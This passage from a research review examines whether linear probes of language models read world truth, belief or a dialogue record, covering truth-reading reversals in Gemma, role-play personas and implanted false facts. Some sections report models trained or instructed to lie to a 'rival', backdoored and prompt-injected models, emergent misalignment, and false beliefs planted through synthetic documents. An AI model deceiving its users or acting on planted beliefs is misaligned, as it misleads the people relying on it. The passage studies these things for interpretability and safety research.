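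The probes seemed to succeed, but *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) reports that Kim and Schuster later traced most of the accuracy to trivial cases that required no real tracking. Still, the same paper finds that models with fewer than a billion parameters can follow the states of entities through a narrative, and that large enough models do it more accurately than people. Its tests used made-up words and improbable objects so that models couldn't succeed by guessing what usually happens. But the tests only measure behaviour, so a model could pass them by going back over the text when asked.

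Feng and colleagues offer better evidence of an internal record. Their propositional probes are meant to recover WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist) from the sentences about Greg the nurse and Laura the physicist. Both names and both jobs are in the text, so finding "nurse" in the activations doesn't show whose job it is. The researchers identified what they call a binding subspace, a set of directions along which the activations for "Greg" and "nurse" are similar and those for "Greg" and "physicist" are not. The probe can match names to jobs by comparing them within that subspace. The probes were trained on simple template sentences, but they still worked when the researchers rewrote the same information as short stories or translated it into Spanish.

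The decoded propositions stayed faithful to the context in three cases where the model's answers did not. In the first, the input contained a prompt injection, which is an instruction planted to hijack the model. In the second, the model had a backdoor, meaning that someone had trained it to misbehave on a particular trigger. In the third, the model's answers showed gender bias.

This rules out that the probes merely anticipate the answer. They also can't be reading world truth, since there is no fact about this Greg outside the text. They could still be reading either belief or the record, which are particularly hard to separate here. A reader of "Greg is a nurse" has no reason to doubt it, but may also just be accepting it for the exercise, as one does with a novel. The mismatch between the probes' readings and the output counts slightly against calling the state a belief, because a belief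 is supposed to guide what the model does. But the criterion doesn't require a belief to determine the output every time, and a person who gives a wrong answer under pressure can still believe the right one.

A proposition like WorksAs(Greg, nurse) has places for a person and a job, but not for a speaker. That is enough for the container account of common ground. It is not enough for a commitment store, which would have to distinguish "Ana claims that Greg is a nurse" from "Ben claims that Greg is a nurse", and both from Ana and Ben agreeing that he is.

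### When the record changes

Speakers also revise what they said earlier in a conversation. If a user schedules a meeting for Tuesday and later moves it to Thursday, both days are in the transcript but only Thursday is current. *When Context Changes* (2026) examines model failures on such updates. The researchers trained a linear probe on the final-layer activation at the answer position to identify the current value among 21 options. On 1,200 dialogues, each scored by a probe that hadn't been trained on it, accuracy was 91.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and 89.7% for Llama-3.1-8B.

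When the models wrongly answered with the old value, the probe still gave the current value an average probability of 84.8% in Qwen and 82.2% in Llama. It did about as well when the models answered with the value of another variable. So a model can encode the updated value until it answers and still give the outdated one.

This test is harder than decoding a text that never changes, because a state that registered only which sentences had appeared would contain both values and wouldn't show which was current. But a state that favoured the latest mention could still pass. To rule that out, some dialogues would have to include a proposed change that the other party rejects, so that the latest value mentioned isn't the current one.

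The result doesn't separate record from belief, because news that the meeting has moved to Thursday should change both. The paper also warns that recovering a value from the activations doesn't show that the unmodified model uses it, and on the failed items the model evidently didn't use it enough.

### Whose truth is it?

An assertion can change what a listener thinks the speaker believes, even if the listener doesn't accept the assertion. A probe might pick up that attributed belief. Schouten and colleagues describe a study by Zhu and others (2024) that looked for representations of attributed beliefs. It paired short stories with beliefs that may be correct from an all-knowing point of view and incorrect from the main character's, or the other way round. For example, if Mary leaves a book on the table and her brother moves it to a shelf while she is out, "The book is on the table" is true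 as far as Mary knows but false in the story.

Linear probes could decode both perspectives accurately. Steering along the directions they found improved the model's performance on tasks about other people's beliefs, which suggests that the model uses those directions. So a model can represent the same sentence as true for one party and false for another. A record with a separate list for each speaker would require at least this ability.

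The representation of Mary's beliefs isn't yet a record of her commitments, because she hasn't told anyone where the book is. If she lied and said it was in the kitchen, her belief and her commitment would differ, and a probe for her belief should ignore the lie. The all-knowing perspective is what the narrator has established, not the model's own belief about the world. The probes therefore aren't reading what is true in the real world, but they leave open whether the model believes the story or accepts it as a story.

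The finding makes any truth probe harder to interpret in a dialogue, because if a partner's assertion changes the reading, the probe may have picked up the partner's point of view. Schouten and colleagues left specific people out of their data to reduce this risk, which isn't possible in a dialogue because it always has speakers.

### Private and shared information

Only one of the early studies, Madureira and Schlangen's *Can Visual Dialogue Models Do Scorekeeping?* (2022), tried to read the record itself. It applied Lewis's idea of a conversational scoreboard to a dataset of dialogues about photographs. In each dialogue, a questioner who has only a caption asks ten questions of an answerer who can see the picture. If the fourth question is whether it is sunny and the answer is yes, "it is sunny" is private to the answerer for the first three turns and shared from the fourth on.

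The advantage of this design over all the others is that it changes only the status of the proposition between the two parties. The weather in the picture and the answerer's opinion of it stay the same, so a probe on the answerer's side that detects the change can't be reading whether the proposition is true or what the answerer believes about the weather.

The researchers took three pairs of neural networks that others had trained to play the two roles. They turned each question and answer into a proposition and its negation, and trained a small classifier on the network's state and a representation of the proposition. They scored the classifier at turn 5, when a fact is about as likely to have come up as not.

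| Task at turn 5 | Accuracy | Accuracy when the dialogue state is random or blank during training |
|---|---|---|
| Private or shared, answerer | 77% | 63–69% |
| Private or shared, questioner | 78–79% | 60–63% |
| Private or shared and true or false, answerer | 61–62% | 35–38% |

The last column shows the classifier's accuracy when it was given only the proposition. It is well above 50% for "private or shared" because some topics tend to come up early in these dialogues and others late. The networks' states still improved accuracy, but by less than the raw accuracies suggest. On a sample of 94 items, people got 97.5% right on "private or shared", while the classifiers got between 73% and 80%.

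The classifiers were also inconsistent over time. A fact should go from private to shared once, at the right turn, and stay shared. The predictions did this for only 38% of propositions. They changed at the right turn for 60%, but many of those also changed at other turns. The classifiers sometimes gave a proposition and its negation the same truth value. Madureira and Schlangen conclude that the models track moderately well which propositions are true and which are shared, and suggest that the training task did little to encourage better tracking. These networks are far weaker than current language models, so the low scores are little evidence of what a probe would find in a current model.

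The design has a weakness that better models wouldn't fix. A classifier could do well on "private or shared" just by detecting whether the weather had come up, because "it is sunny" and "it is not sunny" become shared at the same turn, when both parties know which one is true. The four-way task is harder to pass this way because it also requires the truth value, but for shared facts the classifier can read that off the answer.

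We can partly check whether the classifier is detecting the topic by looking at the answerer's state. At each turn, this state already includes the next question, so at one point the weather has come up but the answerer hasn't yet given the answer. If the classifier were detecting the topic, it should tend to label the proposition as shared one turn too early. Comparing early and late errors, separately for the answerer and the questioner, would show whether this happens.

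Madureira and Schlangen also assume that whatever the answerer discloses immediately becomes a shared commitment, though they acknowledge that real dialogue doesn't always work this way. Under the grounding theory of the psychologist Herbert Clark and his colleagues, a contribution enters common ground only after the parties have given each other enough evidence that they understand and accept it. In Madureira and Schlangen's dialogues, the questioner never disputes an answer, so what has been asserted and what has been agreed are always the same.

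Language models may also fail to distinguish a claim that has been asserted from one that has been accepted. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* cites Shaikh and others (2024), who found that models do less than people to establish common ground and tend to presume it. Such a model might represent a claim as settled as soon as someone makes it. If a probe's output changed at that moment, the probe could be reading what the model represents as common ground, even though the claim would not yet be common ground by the linguists' definition.

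## Why do truth readings flip during a conversation?

A single assertion can move a truth reading, and a conversation of several turns can reverse it, so that the probe scores false answers above true ones. Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind found such reversals in Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight chat model. They also varied who wrote the conversation, which side the model was arguing and whether the text was fiction, which narrows down what the probe could be measuring.

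### The margin

The researchers had a language model write yes/no questions and then rewrite each one so that the opposite answer became true. Without this balance, a probe could score well just by detecting the word "Yes". Some questions were generic, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space. Others concerned the topic of one conversation, such as whether the model experiences qualia (subjective conscious experiences).

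The probe is a logistic regression on the activation at the answer token, fitted to 90% of the generic questions. Let φ(q, a) be its score for answer a to question q, before conversion to a probability. If a⁺ is the factual answer and a⁻ the other one, then

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

where the sum runs over all the questions in a set. The table uses invented scores for two questions about chakras, which some Indian religious traditions describe as energy centres in the body.

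| Question and time | Score of factual answer | Score of other answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, before the conversation | 2.0 | −1.0 | 3.0 |
| B, before the conversation | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| A, after the conversation | −2.0 | 1.5 | −3.5 |
| B, after the conversation | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The margin falls from 4.0 to −3.0, although the probe still ranks the answers to question B correctly. A shift that affects both answers equally doesn't change the margin. One of the real conversations pushed all the scores somewhat towards "non-factual", so the researchers also plotted the two kinds of answer separately, and the reversal was still clear.

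### Opposite day

In the first demonstration, the user starts a game by announcing that it is opposite day and asking for the opposite of every real answer. The assistant follows the rules by replying that it is not opposite day and that it won't do this. It then says that the Fortune 500 companies are based in Antarctica and that the Earth is larger than the sun.

After the announcement, the probe separated factual from non-factual answers much less well, and after the two examples it scored non-factual answers as more factual. Gemma's accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0% to 11.8%, so it was mostly following the setup. A probe for ethical and unethical answers reversed in the same way. Qwen3 14B, a model from another developer, showed both reversals, but with more noise.

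Gemma still had the correct information about the sun's size. Lampinen and colleagues suspected that this first probe tracked correct behaviour, which usually coincides with the truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) calls this kind of overlap "perfect aliasing" and shows that it can make a probe's readings badly misleading. In the experiment, the system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu rewarded a Gemma 2 9B model for doing this and trained a truth probe on the ally trials only.

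On the rival trials, the probe's AUROC at the final layer was 0.006. The answer the game prescribes to a rival is always the opposite of the truth, so the same probe scores 1 − 0.006 = 0.994 as a detector of the prescribed answer, and its low score need not mean that the model had inverted the truth. When Jayabahu trained a probe on both kinds of trial, labelled by the actual bit, its AUROC was 1.000 on the same activations. This second probe had about twice as many training examples, and it may only have found a copy of the bit stated in the prompt. Even so, its result shows that the actual bit could still be read from the activations on which the first probe failed.

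The same problem affects an earlier experiment on instructed lying. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) told models to judge statements incorrectly, and Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on simple affirmative statements fell from 97% to 10%. Probes could still predict whether the model would answer "True" or "False", which they took as a sign that the factual information survived. But they trained a separate probe for each instruction. If a model nearly always gives the opposite of the true answer, a probe that predicts its answer also predicts the truth when its output is reversed, so the result can't show whether the probe reads the truth or the model's answer.

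Lampinen and colleagues addressed the overlap by adding opposite-day versions of the generic questions to the training data, labeled according to the real facts. A direction that tracked the expected answer would misclassify these examples. They used probes trained this way for all later results except comparisons.

This rules out one rival explanation, but world truth, belief and the dialogue record remain as hard to separate as before. Opposite day works only because both parties know that the Earth is smaller than the sun, and each knows that the other knows it. So even while the assistant says the reverse, "The Earth is smaller than the sun" is true, presumably believed by the model, and still common ground.

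### Two conversations that reverse the reading

The researchers next used two longer conversations that Gemma had not produced. One is part of a published exchange with a chatbot about its own consciousness. In the other, the assistant starts by describing the spiritual power of chakras and ends by describing itself as a god. The researchers replayed each conversation to Gemma, stopping at various turns to ask generic questions and questions about the conversation's topic.

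In both conversations, the margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same, while the margin for questions on the topic became negative. Gemma's answers changed in a similar pattern. The table shows how often it answered correctly.

| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
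| What kind of system the model is | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | not tested | 0% |

Gemma scored 0% on the questions about chakras. A model that was only confused would have guessed and scored about 50%, so Gemma was consistently giving the answers that fitted the conversation.

The facts about chakras didn't change during the conversation, so they can't explain why the reading reversed. This conversation is better evidence than the one about consciousness, because the "correct" answers about consciousness assume that Gemma has no experiences, which is more open to dispute.

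The same probe still ranked the generic questions correctly at the end of the same conversations, so a probe fault that affects everything in a long context also can't easily explain the reversal. The rotation that Adarsh and colleagues measured would make a fixed probe read backwards if it exceeded 90 degrees, but it would have to be specific to the topic. Nor can the reversal come from a single signal for how reliable the text is, because that signal would lower the generic margin too.

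However, the readings for generic questions were steady partly because of how Lampinen and colleagues chose which layer to read. They chose it partly by how well the probe sorted held-out generic questions in the conversations they were studying. This is less of a concern because the generic questions had the higher margins at every layer from about a third of the way through the model, where factual answers first became reliably decodable. The researchers also found similar reversals both with probes trained without opposite day and with contrast-consistent search.

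A change in belief is a more plausible explanation for the flip than a change in world truth, since the model might have been persuaded. But many of the striking claims in the chakras conversation are the assistant's own, and by the Bayesian standard used earlier for the Canberra dialogue, its own speeches shouldn't lower its accuracy from 77.8% to zero. The model might still treat any text as evidence, including its own, and change its beliefs accordingly. Its beliefs would then behave very much like a record of what has been said.

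Truth readings shifted less in smaller models. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma showed the same reversals more weakly, and the 4-billion-parameter one showed little reliable change. A probe that tracks truth about the world would give stable readings, but so would any probe on a model too weak to follow the conversation. The researchers couldn't tell whether the difference came from size itself or from poorer use of context.

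### Whose words, and which side?

Replaying a conversation attributes claims to the model that it didn't write itself. To test whether this affected the readings, the researchers had Gemma write its own replies in the consciousness conversation, keeping the user's messages as close as possible to the originals. The readings reversed in much the same way.

That result fits a dialogue record better than it fits belief, because the transcript assigns the same commitments to the assistant whoever wrote them. A person who finds her signature on a statement she never wrote may be held to it publicly, but she needn't start believing it. Gemma, though, may be unable to tell which assistant turns it produced. If it treats them all as its own, any account in which its earlier words affect the reading predicts the same result for both conversations.

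In the more informative experiment, two language models took opposite sides in an argument about whether they are conscious. After a few turns, the truth reading swung back and forth depending on which side Gemma was playing.

If the probe read a single common ground, its reading should settle somewhere in the middle, because the debaters disagree throughout and so, on Farkas and Bruce's account, neither claim has entered the common ground. A separate list of commitments for each debater does predict the swings, provided that the probe reads the current speaker's list. A stable belief about consciousness predicts no swings, and a rational listener who had heard both sides several times would have little reason to reverse her view at every turn.

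A simpler possible explanation is that the reading follows the latest claim. In an alternating argument, the side Gemma is playing is also the side that has just spoken, so this would produce the same swings.

The fiction experiment shows that the content of the assistant's words is not enough to move the reading. After the assistant wrote a story, at a user's request, about a civilisation inside the sun, the margin for questions about the story had barely changed. A second story, about a language model named Gemma that becomes conscious, moved the readings somewhat more, but much less than the conversation on the same subject did. The assistant writes declarative sentences that are false in the real world in both fiction and conversation, but as a storyteller it doesn't vouch for them.

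The smaller change after stories is what we would expect from a proper record of the model's assertions, since it has to keep fiction separate from assertion. A bare list of the sentences in the assistant's turns would have changed just as much after the stories. But beliefs should also change less, because a story about people living in the sun is no reason to believe that they do. The stories therefore count against the cruder kinds of record but don't help decide whether the readings reflect a record or a belief.

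In a further test, the researchers added one exchange to the end of the chakras conversation. The user says that the assistant has been under evaluation and asks it to report any problems with its replies. The assistant criticises its earlier claims, giving examples. The chakra margin moved a long way back towards the correct answers but did not become positive.

The incomplete recovery could still fit the idea that retraction deletes claims from a commitment store, because the assistant cited only examples and may never have withdrawn many of its claims. The generic margin also fell, which the researchers hadn't expected, although accuracy on generic questions stayed at 94.8%. They suggest that playing a critic might make the model less confident in its other answers. The reliability signal described in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* offers another explanation.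 When an assistant admits to misleading the user, it labels the preceding text as unreliable, which could reduce the gap between true and false answers on every subject.

### The role-play explanation

Lampinen and colleagues interpret their results as role play rather than a deeper change in the model's knowledge or beliefs. They think the conversation suggests a character, and the model's representations change to suit whichever character it is playing. One of the researchers is Murray Shanahan, whose account of chatbots as characters came up earlier.

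This explanation fits nearly all the observations. Gemma can play a mystic whether or not it wrote the mystic's earlier lines, and it can switch roles during an argument. When asked for a science-fiction story, it plays an author, who doesn't believe that anyone lives in the sun. Readings on general science don't flip because a mystic can still agree that sound doesn't travel through a vacuum.

There is also independent evidence that models drift between characters. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that models learn to simulate many characters in initial training, and that later training selects and refines an "Assistant" among them. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked three models, including Gemma 2 27B, along the main direction in which their representations of different roles vary. The models moved away from the Assistant most often in conversations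 about philosophy and therapy, and generally stayed stable in conversations about coding. One would therefore expect drift in a long discussion of machine consciousness, but nobody has shown that this drift causes truth readings to flip.

It is hard to tell from these experiments whether the model is playing a role or keeping a record of what each speaker has asserted. Once the assistant has said that chakras heal illness, the claim is both one of its commitments and a belief of its character. Both explanations predict that replayed and live conversations will produce similar readings, that the readings will shift between debaters, and that asking the assistant to criticize itself will move them back.

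The record and character explanations differ on propositions that nobody has asserted. A record should contain the assistant's claims and whatever follows from them, while a character also has opinions on subjects that never came up. For example, a mystic who has spoken only about chakras might be expected to endorse astrology. After the chakras conversation, Gemma's accuracy on questions about what kind of system it is fell from 90.0% to 63.3%. This drop might reflect a character's unstated opinions, but a record could also explain much of it, because the assistant had by then called itself a god, which arguably rules out being a language model.

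Someone playing a role accepts its claims for the purpose of the performance, which is close to acceptance in Stalnaker's sense and requires no belief. In studies of historical characters, the researchers assign the role, but here the conversation suggests it. If a model can't step outside a role suggested this way, it is less clear that it still has a belief the role hasn't changed. The reversed readings don't settle whether it does. Jayabahu found one case in which a fixed probe's AUROC fell to 0.282 on a new task, while probes retrained for that task reached 1.000. Gemma might similarly still have represented the facts about chakras along some direction that the researchers didn't measure.

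A probe at the answer token reads the activation after the answer has been chosen, so the researchers steered Gemma along a different direction, found at the token just before the answer. With no conversation, this made Gemma more likely to answer "Yes" to chakra questions. After the chakras conversation, the same steering made it more likely to answer "No". The effect did not reverse in the consciousness conversation. A direction can evidently have opposite effects early and late in a conversation, but this experiment doesn't test whether the direction behind the margin guides Gemma's answers.

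The evidence comes from very few long conversations, because each needed its own set of questions. Lampinen and colleagues did not establish a mechanism for the flips, and they point out that even asking a question might change the role Gemma is playing.

### Stated beliefs and actions

Answers can drift in less dramatic settings. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their positions, had them debate or read, and then asked again. They defined belief by a model's stated positions and its choice of tools for a task, and left the study of internal representations for later work.

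After ten rounds of discussion with another model about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases. When the other model tried to persuade it with relevant facts, it did so in 72.7%. Behaviour did not always change along with stated position. After debate, Claude Sonnet 4 changed its stated position in 24.9% of cases but its behaviour in 40.0%, while GPT-5 changed its behaviour less often than its stated position. During persuasion, stated positions shifted in the early rounds, and behaviour kept changing as the conversation went on.

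The gap between the early shift and the later one may partly reflect how the researchers measured them, since the two measures used different kinds of question and a language model judged which position each action expressed. One could also read the early shift as a new commitment, which a speaker can take on in a single sentence, and the later shift as a change in belief that followed.

The reading experiments are harder to explain by a record of what has been asserted in the dialogue. The models read up to 80,000 words by conservative or progressive figures, and their answers tended to move towards the politics of the text. Grok 4 changed its stated position most often, in 27.2% of cases. A record of the text would contain its author's claims, none of which the model had agreed to.

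Ordinary persuasion doesn't fit the evidence well either. Geng and colleagues masked the sentences most closely related to each survey question, which should have removed much of what could persuade the model. After reading conservative texts with 200 sentences masked, Grok 4 still changed its position in 90% of cases on a smaller set of ten topics. The researchers identified related sentences by similarity of meaning, so they could have missed passages that bore on a question indirectly. Still, the result suggests that the model picked up a general outlook from the texts and answered accordingly, which is more like adopting a role than accepting a list of claims.

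### A Bayesian account of the role

An outlook or a character can itself be something a model has degrees of belief about. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat each exchange in the context as evidence about which of two concepts applies, such as a psychopathic persona or its absence. Steering changes the prior probability of the persona instead. In their model,

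log odds of the persona = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

N is the number of examples in the context, m is the strength of steering, and b is the log odds with no examples and no steering. The constant a sets the weight of steering, and γ sets the weight of the examples. Because of the exponent, each added example has less effect than the one before. With no steering and invented values of b = −6, γ = 2 and α = 0.5, the formula gives these results.

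| Examples in context | Log odds | Probability of the persona |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 2% |
| 4 | −2 | 12% |
| 9 | 0 | 50% |
| 16 | 2 | 88% |
| 25 | 4 | 98% |

The evidence builds up gradually, but the probability changes quickly around the crossover point, which is nine examples here. Steering that adds 2 to the log odds lowers the crossover point to four examples. This is one way a conversation could have little effect for a while and then reverse a model's answers within a few turns.

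The researchers fitted the formula to Llama 3.1 8B's answers on five personas. In each example, the user asks whether the assistant would say some statement, and the assistant answers as the persona would. The formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting correlated at 0.98 with the model's average behaviour. Each example also commits the assistant to an answer, but the model went on to give matching answers to further questions. A role predicts this spread to new propositions, whereas a record of commitments alone doesn't.

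In this account, the belief is about which persona is speaking, not about chakras or Canberra. A model could become nearly certain that it is playing a mystic, and answer as one, without changing what it represents about the human body. Bigelow and colleagues also equate the probability of the persona with the probability of a matching answer. They don't measure belief separately, so the good fit mainly describes how answers change.

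Two of Gemma's results don't fit the simplest version of the formula. In the argument about consciousness, evidence for the two sides should roughly cancel out and leave the log odds near their starting point, but the readings swung at every turn. To produce those swings, the model would have to infer whose turn it is as well as which characters are present. The formula also adds the same amount for a given strength of steering, however long the context is, so steering's effect on the probability can shrink near 0% or 100% but can't reverse. It did reverse after the chakras conversation. This doesn't directly refute the formula, because the direction used on Gemma was for answering "Yes" and not for a persona. Bigelow and colleagues also tested only one way of constructing steering vectors and only concepts with two values.

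## Does playing a character change what a model believes?

If role play explains the reversed readings that Lampinen and colleagues found, explicitly telling a model to play someone with false beliefs should also reverse its truth readings. Benjamin Sturgeon, David Africa and Sid Black tested something close to this in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*. A model playing Charles Darwin in 1882 will readily say that the luminiferous aether transmits light. They asked whether the model also represents that sentence as truer while it plays him.

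It is often unclear what fictional characters believe, so the researchers used 15 historical personas: ten real people, including Thucydides and Richard Nixon, and five types of person, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona, a language model wrote 120 false statements that the persona would have believed and 120 on matching topics that the persona would have rejected. For example, Darwin would have accepted a claim about the aether but not the claim that the Sun orbits the Earth. Both are false, so a probe for what is actually true should treat them alike.

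The researchers changed the models in five ways:

- a system prompt describing the character's identity, era, way of speaking and limits of knowledge;
- up to 32 questions in the context, with first-person biographical answers that fit the character without naming it;
- persona fine-tuning, meaning further training on 300 answers written in character;
- Open Character Training, which trains a model to follow a short account of the character's voice and worldview, then trains it on self-descriptions generated in character;
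- training on bad medical advice, which causes emergent misalignment, where a model trained on one narrow kind of harmful material also behaves badly on unrelated subjects.

Emergent misalignment involves no historical character and serves as a comparison. When asked who it was, Llama 3.3 70B, the main model, identified itself as the character every time with the system prompt, 98.4% of the time with persona fine-tuning, and 50.4% of the time with the biographical examples.

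### How far the readings moved

The probe read the last token of each statement, which the researchers placed in the user's turn. Fine-tuning can rotate a model's truth direction, so they trained a new probe for each fine-tuned model and put the scores on a common scale:

calibrated score = (s − m_false) / (m_true − m_false)

Here s is the raw score, and m_false and m_true are the probe's average scores for false and true sentences. A typical false sentence therefore has a calibrated score of 0, and a typical true one has a calibrated score of 1. The lift is how much a false claim's calibrated score rises. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B.

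| Training | Lift | Claims defended under challenge | Later answers consistent with the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

For the last two columns, the researchers wrote the claim into the assistant's turn as if the model had said it. The user then either objected that many experts disagree or asked a question whose answer depended on the claim.

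Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that prompting and persona fine-tuning change what a model says but leave its representation of truth mostly intact. They suggest that persona fine-tuning points the model to a character it already contains, whereas emergent misalignment gives it a different worldview. The amount of training doesn't explain the difference. An Ada Lovelace model trained on as many examples as the misaligned one defended its claims 3.3% of the time, compared with 45.8% for the misaligned model.

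The rows of the table aren't fully comparable. The +0.124 for character training is how much more the believed falsehoods rose than the matched ones at layer 30, but a probe trained on plain text ranked chat-format statements no better than chance there. At layer 56, which the researchers also used for emergent misalignment, the figure is +0.201, so character training may be closer to emergent misalignment than it appears in the table.

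The +0.28 covers only claims that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible, while the 56% covers all 13 kinds of claim in the test, including plain falsehoods such as "Paris is the capital city of Germany". Readings for plain falsehoods barely moved (+0.01), yet the misaligned models defended them at high rates too, so a model can evidently defend a claim without its truth reading changing much.

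Commitment also requires a speaker to defend a claim under challenge, whether or not she believes it. In one sample dialogue, the fine-tuned Darwin backs away from the aether by admitting that he is no physicist. A sincere Victorian might have done the same, so a low rate of defence doesn't establish disbelief. Still, the persona models defended claims that were true and accepted in their era 64.9% of the time, so they weren't simply deferring to the user. The rate of defence was also somewhat related to the readings, rising from about 7% for believed falsehoods that scored one standard deviation below average to 27% for those that scored one above.

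### The protection gap

A small lift can hide a change in how the model ranks false statements relative to each other. The researchers measured this with

protection gap = change for believed falsehoods − change for matched falsehoods

At layer 30, the system prompt lowered the scores of every kind of statement, including simple facts that are true in any era. Believed falsehoods were "protected" only in that they fell less than matched ones, by 0.91 compared with 1.88, a gap of 0.97. At layer 56, the gap was 0.93 for persona fine-tuning, 0.86 for the system prompt, 0.56 for character training and 0.46 for the biographical examples. These figures are in the probe's raw units, so a gap of 0.93 doesn't mean that the statements moved most of the way from false to true.

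This complicates the conclusion that role play is shallow. Chat formatting shifts absolute scores, so differences between groups of statements are the better measure. For all 15 personas, just naming the character raised the probe's scores for falsehoods the character believed, relative to other statements. A probe of world truth shouldn't behave this way, and neither should a probe of belief if the model's own beliefs stay fixed while it plays a character.

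But the size of the gap depends heavily on the method. With retrained probes and calibrated scores at layer 56, the gap for persona fine-tuning was −0.029, so the apparent protection disappeared. Some of the gap from the biographical examples also had little to do with the particular character. At layer 30 on Llama, a persona's own biography produced a gap of 0.88, compared with 0.67 for a mixture of other personas' biographies and 0.33 for unrelated encyclopedia-style facts. On Qwen 3 8B, however, only the matching biography produced a positive gap.

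Likelihood could explain part of this, because after a prompt about Darwin, a sentence about the aether is less surprising than one saying the Sun orbits the Earth. But the researchers have evidence that the truth probe isn't just detecting what the persona would endorse. A separate endorsement probe distinguished believed falsehoods from matched ones with 95.2% accuracy, and its direction was nearly perpendicular to the truth direction. When they removed the endorsement direction from the character-trained models' activations, 61% of the gap remained on Llama and 78% on Qwen.

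The character-trained Llama models also denied modern truths that the persona's era rejected, such as continental drift, 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did. Retrained probes scored these statements lower than truths the era accepted. The original model's probe didn't confirm the lower scores, possibly because training had rotated the truth direction. Even so, the shift both toward the era's false beliefs and away from modern truths looks more like a changed worldview than a willingness to repeat a few old errors.

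### How deeply does a model hold an implanted fact?

The challenge and follow-up tests come from research on implanting false facts. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 such facts in Llama 3.3 70B, ranging from plausible news to obviously absurd claims, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. They tried persuasive system prompts, direct edits to the model's weights, and fine-tuning on synthetic documents that treat the false facts as true.

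To test whether a model used a fact, the researchers gave it tasks that depended on the fact indirectly. A model that believes cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F should write different code for a smart oven and may estimate a different maintenance budget for a bakery. To test whether the belief was robust, they told the model it had just learned something false and should answer according to what it actually believed. They also had a second model argue against the fact over four turns.

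Prompting and document training both led models to use the facts, except for some absurd ones. When challenged, models often abandoned the prompted beliefs but kept most of those implanted by document training. Direct edits did poorly throughout. Even document training left some inconsistencies. One model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but correctly called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

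The truth probe distinguished less clearly between prompting and document training. It read the last token of the assistant's answer to a multiple-choice question. After either method, it usually scored the false answer as true and the true answer as false, except for the most absurd facts. The probe can therefore give a reversed reading even when the model would abandon the belief in an argument. Telling the model to scrutinise its beliefs lowered the probe's scores for prompted facts more than for trained ones. The prompt may have created a weak belief, or the model may have accepted the fact only for the conversation and stopped accepting it when given that instruction.

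In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues searched a smaller Llama model for any direction that separated implanted falsehoods from truths and worked on an unseen topic. They found one for most of the falsehoods, but not for the most plausible ones implanted by document training. The separation doesn't necessarily mean that the model disbelieved the other falsehoods. The direction also responded to whether text seemed normal or hypothetical, and the training documents often presented their claims as surprising.

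Training on documents can also give a model a general outlook. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained four versions of Qwen3-32B, each on a different set of documents about why people use AI assistants. In one set people mostly want to help others, in another they want to exploit others, in a third they pursue legitimate personal goals, and in the fourth they just want to finish a task. All four sets use the same 1,625 scenarios, so the tasks and settings stay the same while the motives change.

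The researchers fitted a truth direction on the original model, using sentences about cities and Spanish translations, and kept it fixed. They read it at the end of a statement with no earlier text. In each trained model, claims from its own world scored as truer than claims from the other three worlds. Negating the claims lowered the scores for the model's own world and raised them for the others. The model's own world also scored higher on nine separate facts per world.

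The same sentence received different scores in the four models. Its truth can't explain the difference, and nobody could have asserted it because there was no conversation. The natural explanation is that the models had different beliefs. The trained outlook also affected behaviour. Given the same record of exploitative exchanges in a trust game, the model trained on exploitative users sent $0.08 to a person and $7.19 to a random device. But its expectations and choices didn't always match. After a generous record from an AI user, it expected about as much money back as the model trained on helpful users, yet it sent $3.70 while that model sent about $8.60.

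The documents allow another explanation. Kumar and colleagues included arguments for the claim about users in some documents and presupposed it as an accepted, shared fact in others. A model trained on these could learn to believe the claim and also learn that everyone takes it for granted. Belief and presumed common ground would then agree, as they do for "Canberra is the capital" in an empty context.

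### Naming a character or stating the claim

In Llama 3.3 70B, a prompt arguing for a false fact usually reversed the reading, while a prompt naming a character with false beliefs shifted it only selectively, if at all. These two results look hard to reconcile. The long conversations, run on Gemma 3 27B, also produced reversals.

| What came before the reading | Were the test claims, or close relatives, already in the context? | Where the probe read | Result |
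|---|---|---|---|
| A prompt naming a character (Sturgeon and colleagues) | no | end of a statement in the user's turn | small selective shift |
| A prompt arguing for a false fact (Slocum and colleagues) | yes, asserted | end of the assistant's answer | reversal, except for the most absurd facts |
| A conversation about chakras or consciousness (Lampinen and colleagues) | yes, asserted | the assistant's "Yes" or "No" | reversal on the topic |
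| A story written by the assistant (Lampinen and colleagues) | yes, as fiction | the assistant's "Yes" or "No" | much smaller change |
| Training on world descriptions (Kumar and colleagues) | no | end of a bare statement | the model's own world scored as truer |

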